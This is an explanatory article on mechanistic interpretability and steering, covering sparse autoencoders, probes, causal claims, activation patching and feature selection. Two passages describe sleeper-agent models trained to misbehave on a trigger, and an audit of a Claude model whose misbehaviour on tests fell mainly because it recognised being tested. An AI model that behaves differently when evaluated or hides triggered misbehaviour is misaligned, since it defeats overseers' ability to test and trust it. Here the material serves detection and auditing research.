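# Steering image and language models to test and use interpretability hypotheses

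## Neurons, features, circuits and what it means to intervene on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers propose hypotheses about what a network's parts do, for example that one unit in an image classifier detects dog heads, or that one pattern of numbers inside a chatbot stands for the colour blue. Such a hypothesis also suggests a way to control the network. If the pattern does stand for blue, strengthening it while the chatbot writes should bring blue things into the text, and removing it should take them out. An intervention is a deliberate change to something inside the network while everything else runs as usual. Steering is an intervention that pushes the output in a chosen way. Its best-known demonstrations, such as Golden Gate Claude from the AI company Anthropic, are mostly striking single examples, and Bhalla, Srinivas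 and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that few researchers systematically measure how well their methods control a model.

### How three kinds of model produce output

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, which it computes anew for each input. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer computes its list and stay the same from one input to the next. A neuron is a single hidden unit of the network. It typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and replaces a negative result with zero, a step known as ReLU.

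An image classifier starts from the colour values of the pixels. In InceptionV1, an older Google classifier that much of this research studies, a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the picture, which produces a map of activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for wheels and floppy ears in later ones. The last layer gives each category a score, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. An experimenter can set a neuron in any earlier layer to zero, across the whole picture or in one corner of it, and check whether the probability of "Labrador" falls.

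A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and this vector begins the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling:

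$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. A change can be made to a neuron, a component's output or the stream, and a change to the stream at layer 10 is available to every later layer. The position of the change also matters, because attention in these models uses no information from later tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the activations at the word "bar" are therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention closing times or metal.

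A diffusion image generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps, often a few dozen. A separate text model first turns the prompt, such as "a red bicycle", into vectors, which the image network uses through its attention layers. At every step, the same image network takes in the noisy picture, the step number and the prompt vectors, and estimates the noise in the picture. The program subtracts part of that estimate and passes the result to the next step. (Many generators work on a compressed version of the image and expand it to pixels at the end.) An experimenter can choose which denoising steps to change, whereas a classifier has no such steps. Early steps tend to settle the layout and late ones the detail, so the same intervention can move the bicycle if applied early, or change only details such as its paint if applied late.

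### Directions and features

A layer with *d* activations maps each input to a point *h* in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector φ in that space. One can measure *h* along φ by taking the dot product φ·*h*, or push *h* along φ by replacing it with *h* + αφ for some strength α. A single neuron is the simplest case, a direction with all its weight on one coordinate.

A feature is a direction or unit hypothesised to stand for one concept. For example, Olah and colleagues studied a unit in InceptionV1 that fires for dog heads seen from any angle. For a language model, Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which can shift the output towards blue things when manipulated. They reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression, while much of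 the literature uses it for anything that predicts a concept. Here it means a candidate that may turn out not to affect the concept's expression.

The assumption that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, *h* ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which many concepts behave this way but others lie along curved surfaces or spread over several dimensions. The survey treats linearity as a useful approximation. Where that approximation fails for a concept, adding a single vector is the wrong kind of intervention.

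Inside an MLP, neurons are a natural place to look for features because ReLU acts on each one separately. No such operation singles out the individual coordinates of the residual stream. But even a single neuron often responds to several concepts, which is called polysemanticity. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Polysemanticity complicates interventions, since switching off the "cat" neuron also removes whatever it contributed to processing cars.

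The usual explanation is superposition, the proposal that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart in the plane. The dot product of any two directions is then −0.5. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, each measures 0.5, half its true strength. The scheme therefore works as long as features are rarely on together, but it makes each neuron respond to at least two features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and found that they represented extra features in this way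 when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

It is less certain that large models do the same. Barez and colleagues note that mixed neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's mixed neurons, and blames the architecture and weak tools instead.

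### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of overlapping directions, one would like to recover the list of directions and the amount of each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train for this purpose on activations collected from the first. Jørgensen and Hansen write its two halves as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

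The encoder turns an activation *x* into *z*, a much longer list with one entry per SAE feature. The function σ sets small or negative entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each entry of *z* by that feature's decoder direction, a row of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, and adding up the results along with a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and the reconstruction *x̂* plus a penalty on the number or total size of the non-zero entries in *z*. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, and none would need to mean anything. The penalty forces the SAE to rebuild each token's activation from a handful of features, and in practice many of these features fire for one recognisable thing.

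An encoder's weights detect a feature, and doing this well may require subtracting other signals that happen to occur alongside it. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore take the decoder direction as the better representation of the feature itself. It is also the vector one would add to steer the model.

People or language models label an SAE's features afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which each feature fires most, so each label is another hypothesis. The SAE also reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. They measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the original activations and their reconstructions, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point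 can also learn substantially different features from the same data, which makes it hard to regard either set as the definitive list of concepts in the model.

### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts hypothesised to carry out a computation together. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid of weights linking an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one in the next stage, and found that the strong positive weights follow the shape of the curve. They understood the arrangement well enough to set all the weights by hand and get a detector that closely mimicked the trained one. The standard language-model example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (separate units within an attention component) together continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text.

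A circuit hypothesis predicts more than a feature hypothesis because it specifies which parts of the model act on which others. It therefore predicts where cutting a connection should stop an effect and where it should not. Its usual weakness is incompleteness, since a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may be one of several ways the model produces it.

### Reading a model and changing it

The most common way to look for a concept in a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. Researchers label some inputs, such as true and false statements, record the model's activations on them, and fit the probe. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a linear probe locates the concept as a vector. This vector looks much like a direction researchers could use to steer the model.

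Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can show that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. The information may be left over from an earlier computation and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise. Evidence about what makes a neuron fire is limited in the same way. When researchers optimise an image to excite a curve detector and get curves, they show that curves activate the neuron, but not what effect that activation has on the rest of the model.

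Tiwari and colleagues instructed the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked the SAE's features twice, by how closely each decoder direction aligned with an existing linear probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's own reading. The model kept giving valid True or False answers throughout, so the flips did not come from a broken model.

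The gap is real but a little smaller than in those figures. The shared features were chosen partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so they would be expected to matter more. On statements held out from the ranking, the contrast narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by their angle to the probe, flipped 17.6 per cent. This makes sense because a feature that is inactive on an input contributes nothing there, however well it aligns with the probe. So the probe contained useful information about causes, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them. Bhalla and colleagues use the phrase "predict/control discrepancy" for the general pattern, in which the features that best predict a behaviour differ from those that best steer it.

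An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading. If removing a concept's direction leaves the output unchanged, the model may not have used the concept, or it may also represent the concept elsewhere.

Reading a model's activations is still enough for some jobs. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the detector from a crude contrast between a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. They explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This helps anyone building an alarm, but it also means that the detector's success is almost no evidence that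 one particular direction drives the misbehaviour. The distinction now matters in practice. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists among the current aims of Anthropic's team both monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words, which a good detector could do, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which requires interventions.

Such an experiment has five steps, and their order matters. First, the experimenter states what the part is supposed to do, precisely enough that some result would count against it. For example, if a direction carries "blue", pushing along it should change the colours in a description but leave the grammar alone. Second, the experimenter chooses the part, which may be a neuron, a direction, an SAE feature or a circuit, and the layer and position at which to act on it. Third, they make the change at a known strength.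 Fourth, they run controls, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, to learn what any disturbance of that size would have done. Finally, they judge whether the output changed because the direction carries "blue" or because any push of that size would have changed it.

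## Stating a hypothesis that an intervention could refute

Almost any steering result is compatible with the claim that a direction in a language model "is about sentiment". If steering along the direction makes the model's film reviews more positive, the claim looks right. If the reviews become more negative, the direction may still be about sentiment, with its sign reversed. If nothing changes, the claim may still be true, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

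Suppose a model reads a short film review and then completes the sentence "Overall, this review is" with "positive" or "negative". A testable version of the claim, written down before the run, could look like this:

| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The part | A direction φ of length 1, fitted on a separate set of reviews |
| The place | The residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of the prompt |
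| The inputs covered | English film reviews of under 100 words with a clear verdict |
| The intervention | Replace the reading φ·*h* with the reading from a review of the opposite sentiment |
| The predicted change | The model's answer flips in at least 80 per cent of pairs |
| What should not change | The model's answer to a question about the film's genre |
| Rival explanations | φ tracks genre, because most negative reviews in the sample are of horror films; φ only makes the word "positive" likelier; any change of this size would flip the answer |

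The rival hypotheses matter because they lead to further tests. If φ only makes the word "positive" more likely, the flips should disappear when the prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether the reviewer recommends the film. If φ tracks genre, the model's answer about genre should also change, and φ should fail on horror films that the reviewer liked. The 80 per cent figure is arbitrary, but a researcher who picks it beforehand cannot later decide that 55 per cent was a success.

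The choice of inputs also affects which hypothesis the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that deal with the language. Parts that treat the two prompts alike do not show up. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only slightly while exploring, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a hypothesis. For sentiment, one might explore with pairs that differ only in "wonderful" and "dreadful", then confirm on new reviews that praise and condemn in varied ways.

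### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about neural networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next.

Association concerns statistical relationships observed in a model without intervening on it. Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe that predicts sentiment from layer-12 activations with 92 per cent accuracy on new texts. Knowing the activation *h* changes the probability of the label *y*, so *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*). This supports the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses that information, a limit Belinkov described for probes in general.

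Intervention concerns what happens when an experimenter sets the activation. Pearl marks this with a "do":

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

Here *h̃* is the value the experimenter puts in, and *y* is now the model's answer. Such a result supports the claim that setting this activation changes the model's answers on reviews like those tested, but not the claims that φ is the model's only sentiment mechanism or that the effect carries over to restaurant reviews.

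A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a model that called a particular review negative would have called it positive had an activation been different. Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps. He infers the background conditions from the observed run, changes the one variable, and recomputes the outcome with those conditions fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, standard patching experiments carry out only the middle step, and most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

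This is arguably too strict for questions about the activations themselves. A network is deterministic for a given input and intervention, as Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, so anyone can rerun the same review with one activation changed and see the output. Questions about sentiment are harder. To say what the model would have answered if its internal record of the sentiment had been positive, someone has to specify which other activations would have changed along with φ, and a rerun can't determine that.

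An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For the film reviews it could be the average change in the model's preference for "positive":

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,g(x;\ \text{do}(\varphi \cdot h := r)) - g(x)\,\big]$$

The function *g* is the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", *r* is the reading from a donor review, and the average runs over the reviews the hypothesis covers. For negative reviews with positive donors, the hypothesis predicts a large positive τ.

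An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. If every negative review in a dataset is of a horror film, "φ carries sentiment" and "φ carries genre" fall into the same class. Adding positive reviews of horror films would separate them, but adding more negative ones would not. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if measuring it reveals which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. An experiment may therefore identify the average effect of setting φ without identifying what φ means.

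This gap is easy to overlook in steering. Suppose that adding αφ makes the model's answers steadily more positive as α grows. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence of a "control handle", but not as evidence that the model represents sentiment by φ, since φ may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation does not use. For the stronger claim, they would want the effect to carry over to other kinds of text, leave other concepts unchanged, and combine correctly with the model's other computations.

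Overstated claims may be common. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, under human supervision, compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of cases, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. This figure is uncertain, since it falls to 47 per cent under a more lenient reading of phrases such as "the circuit" and ranged from 34 to 66 per cent in repeat runs with seven models. It is also unclear which rung the word "encodes" belongs on. Joshi and colleagues class it as a counterfactual claim in the survey's instructions but as an association in their checklist for authors. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by stating its estimand.

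### Sufficient, necessary and mediating parts

A part of a model is sufficient for a behaviour if restoring that part alone brings the behaviour back, and necessary if disrupting it breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda test sufficiency by copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not, and necessity by copying in the opposite direction. A part can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

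Suppose a model has two attention heads that respond to praise. Head A responds to adjectives such as "wonderful", head B responds to recommendations such as "go and see it", and the model answers "positive" if either is active. Both are active on "A wonderful film, go and see it", and neither is active on "A dreadful film, stay at home". Copying head A's activation from the good review into the run on the bad one changes the answer to "positive", so head A is sufficient. Copying its inactive value from the bad review into the run on the good one leaves the answer unchanged because head B is still active, so head A is not necessary. An experimenter who only switched off one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the model instead needed both heads to answer "positive", switching off either one would change the answer on the good review, but activating only one would not change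 the answer on the bad review.

Real models contain backups of this kind. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", partly through attention heads that copy the name. When researchers disabled one of these heads, a backup head took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups restored about 70 per cent of a lost effect. A test of necessity would then detect only about 30 per cent of the original head's effect.

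A part can also be sufficient for an answer but reveal little about how the model reached it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its activation already reflects the earlier steps. A test of sufficiency therefore misses the head, even though the head is just as essential.

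A part mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. Changing a review from negative to positive changes the model's answer, and one can ask how much of that change passes through φ. Asiaee scores patching experiments with a ratio that suits this question, limited to values between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

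Suppose *g* is 4 on the positive review and −4 on the negative one. When the experimenter copies the reading along φ from the positive review into the model's run on the negative one, *g* on the negative review rises to 2. Then Δ = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The rest of the model may still contribute more than the remaining quarter, because the shares of different parts can add up to more than 100 per cent. In the example with two heads, either head alone restores the answer completely, so their shares add up to 200 per cent.

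Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish mediation from amplification. In mediation, part A affects the output through part B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens the signal. Replacing the whole of A or B gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change only what A passes to one later part.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

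A hypothesis can also describe a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory that treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other.

A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines them:

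$$S_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad w = x_3, \qquad S_2 = S_1 + w$$

The hypothesis also places the first sum, *S*₁, in a hidden neuron labelled L3. On the inputs 1, 3, 5, the algorithm computes *S*₁ = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it computes *S*₁ = 9 and outputs 15. If *S*₁ in the first calculation is replaced with its value from the second, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter makes the matching change in the network by recording the value of L3 during the run on 4, 5, 6 and inserting it into L3 during the run on 1, 3, 5. If the network then outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 plays the role of *S*₁.

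The prediction is a strict test because 14 is not the correct total for either input, and most rival hypotheses predict other numbers. If the network ignores L3, the output should stay at 9. The output should be 10 if L3 carries only the third number, 11 if it carries only the second, and 15 if it carries the whole total. An output of 12 would be ambiguous because L3 could be carrying either the first number (4 + 3 + 5) or the second and third together (1 + 5 + 6), and the researcher would need another pair of inputs to decide.

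Some competing hypotheses predict the same outputs for every swap, so this experiment cannot distinguish them. Suppose L3 were a group of neurons that stored the first two numbers separately for a later layer to add. Swapping the whole group would give the same outputs as if it stored their sum.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Here are four swaps of *S*₁, with invented results for the network:

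| Original input | Donor input | Algorithm's output after the swap | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 |
| 2, 2, 7 | 6, 1, 0 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 14 |
| 0, 8, 3 | 5, 5, 1 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 11 |

Three of the four match, so the score is 0.75. In the last row the network gave the same answer it gives without the swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100 per cent the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and that a lower score measures how well the algorithm approximates it. A network can also get every ordinary sum right and still score badly, because it has found a good solution that differs from the hypothesised algorithm.

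A swap is too easy to pass when the algorithm predicts no change. If the original input is 1, 3, 5 and the donor is 2, 2, 9, then *S*₁ is 4 in both, so even a neuron with no role would pass. Similarly, in a balanced set of reviews, about half of all random pairs share the same sentiment, so an irrelevant direction would score about 50 per cent. Counting only pairs with opposite sentiments excludes these easy cases.

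The same method applies to language models. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the example of a transformer that adds two-digit numbers. In 17 + 25, the units produce a carry of 1. If an experimenter replaces that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm predicts the wrong answer, 32. When a variable lies along a direction instead of in a single neuron, the experimenter can rotate the activation so that the direction becomes one coordinate, swap that coordinate, and rotate back. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) calls this a distributed interchange intervention. The swap of sentiment readings in the first table is a simple case.

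The score depends on how many units are swapped. Asiaee took a classifier of handwritten digits, merged 512 of its hidden neurons into 256 units, and compared the simplified network with the original under random swaps. The two agreed on 98.4 per cent of trials when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Researchers therefore have to state which interventions a hypothesis covers, as well as which inputs.

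It also takes a fair number of swaps to measure the score. Asiaee gives a standard bound for the number *n* needed to get within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 738 swaps. The bound assumes that the researcher fixed *n* in advance. Someone who watches the score and stops when it looks favourable needs a different calculation, which Asiaee supplies. Trying many neurons and reporting the best one requires a further correction. Even a precise score does not settle which hypothesis is correct, since several can provably fit the same evidence.

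### Whether improving a task is enough

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should measure their progress on proxy tasks. These are tasks that researchers can attempt with today's models, and success on them would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. On this view, a hypothesis about a direction is successful if acting on the hypothesis improves the result on the proxy task.

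Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The auditors learned something important from this without first proving that the direction was the model's only representation of being tested.

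Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, but found it hard to say what the improvement meant. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false.

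Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy means little unless it rules out explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet audit, for example, the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention would have produced the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and doubt that it happened, but they call it important to check. An auditor needs to rule it out, because otherwise the 8 per cent may not show how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

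The two positions overlap considerably in practice. Nanda and colleagues warn against overfitting to a proxy, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. But they also accept predicting that "intervention X will have effect Y" as a proxy task, which closely resembles the first table above. The positions still differ on how many rival explanations to exclude before moving on. An effect on the task may well be enough for a quick exploration. The causal demands make more sense when people plan to rely on a direction with new inputs, where a rival explanation could start to predict different results.

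It is less clear how much the formal theory adds to careful testing. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes failures like those of the SAE classifiers "predictable rather than surprising", but so far this is mostly an explanation after the fact. They acknowledge that testing the framework's predictions in advance is still future work.

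## Choosing which part of the model to change

The test plan for the film reviews listed a direction φ but left open how to find it and why to choose a direction. An experimenter could instead change a single neuron, a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the outputs of a few attention heads. People usually pick a part by looking at which inputs activate it, but those inputs are often a poor guide to what the part controls.

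### Directions from labelled contrasts

To get a direction for a concept, a researcher can record the model's activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it, average each group, and subtract. The result is the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}$$

Adding *v* to an activation shifts it by the difference between the two averages. The method needs no training, and a few dozen examples can be enough. The researcher also knows which concept the direction is supposed to represent, because they chose the labels.

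It is harder to know what else the steering vector encodes. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first of which rises with praise and the second with horror. Two positive reviews of comedies give (4, 1) and (6, 1), and two negative reviews of horror films give (1, 5) and (3, 5). Subtracting the negative average, (2, 5), from the positive average, (5, 1), gives the steering vector *v* = (3, −4). Adding *v* to the first negative review gives (4, 1), the same activations as the first positive review, so the steering will look successful even though *v* changes genre more than sentiment.

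The researcher can fix this by balancing the data. If they add positive reviews of horror films at (4, 5) and (6, 5), and negative reviews of comedies at (1, 1) and (3, 1), the averages become (5, 3) and (2, 3), and *v* = (3, 0). In a real layer with thousands of dimensions, differences in length, tone or vocabulary can also affect *v*, and researchers can only balance the differences they think of.

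Even a clean contrast doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when summed, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so they don't show that difference-in-means vectors usually behave this way, but they are a good reason to state the strength in the hypothesis.

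### What activates a feature and what it changes

An SAE offers thousands of candidate directions without requiring labelled contrasts, including some for concepts that researchers would not have thought to look for. To steer towards hair, one can search the feature labels for "hair", but the labels usually describe the texts on which a feature fires, not the effect of steering with it.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in Google's Gemma 2 models. One, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. The other, in layer 22, by contrast, steers the model towards writing about hair. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

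To tell such features apart in advance, Arad and colleagues define two scores. Both use a list ℓ of 20 tokens for each feature, which comes from a technique called the logit lens. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that normally turns the model's final activations into token scores, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score measures how far the words that activate the feature match this list:

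$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

*T* holds the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences. If 16 of 20 such tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.8.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. Of the tokens on the list, ℓ\* is the one that the model now ranks highest. If *r* is its rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary, then

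$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any highly ranked token, and the output score is roughly the probability that the push gives to the best token on the list. The output score is 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature, whose input score is 0.82.

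In a sample of 6,800 features from the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, most features with a high input or output score scored close to zero on the other. Input scores are high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between tend to score low on both. The few features that score high on both often promote a word's usual neighbours instead of the word itself. For example, one has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it produces text full of "lenses".

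Selecting features by output score makes steering work better. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. Selecting by output score also improved the results among late-layer features alone, so the benefit does not come only from favoring late layers.

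This test favours the output score somewhat, since both use the same list of tokens. A more independent test is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Compared with using unfiltered features in the same experiment, keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average, on a scale of 0 to 2, from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (1.9 times) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (1.2 times). The claimed improvement of two to three times is larger because it compares these results with an earlier team's lower figures. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores below 0.1, so it can't help someone steer towards those concepts.

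A single neutral prompt can also miss a feature that matters only in certain contexts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a relative of the SAE, that both fire on "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature had strong connections to later features for colour codes in programming, so the researchers asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature then changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

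The same researchers tested how well a reader could identify the effective feature in advance. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five lookalike features, of which only one in each group would steer the model on a given prompt, and asked it to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens each feature promotes improved the score only slightly, to 0.446. Adding the later features each one connects to, instead of those tokens, gave 0.381, and all three kinds of information gave 0.355. With ten groups these figures are rough, but they suggest that descriptions can produce a shortlist and that the experimenter then has to try each candidate.

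### Ranking attention heads by their effect

Some traits, such as writing in verse, don't show up in any single token, so a score based on the next token is little help in finding the parts of the model responsible for them. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) scores whole replies instead. It works with attention heads because they carry information from one position in the text to another.

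Their method starts with a pair of prompts, such as requests to answer "What is time?" in prose and in verse, and the model's reply to each. They then rerun the prose prompt with one head's output replaced by its output on the verse prompt. The head's score is based on how probable each complete reply has become:

$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

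Here *z* is the head's output and π is the probability the model gives to a reply. Suppose patching one head gives log-probabilities of −60 for the verse reply and −40 for the prose reply, and patching another gives −75 and −38. The scores are −20 and −37, so the first head ranks higher, even though the prose reply is still more likely after patching it. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched model's preference between the replies, which is the same for every head, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking. After scoring every head on 50 pairs of prompts, they steer the top few per cent together, for instance by adding a difference-in-means vector to each.

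One variant needs less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the scores of all the heads from two forward passes and one backward pass. Another sets each head's output to zero instead of patching it. One baseline chooses heads at random. The other trains a linear probe on each head and keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate. A steered reply counts as a success only if a judge model gives it top marks for showing the trait, staying on topic and being fluent.

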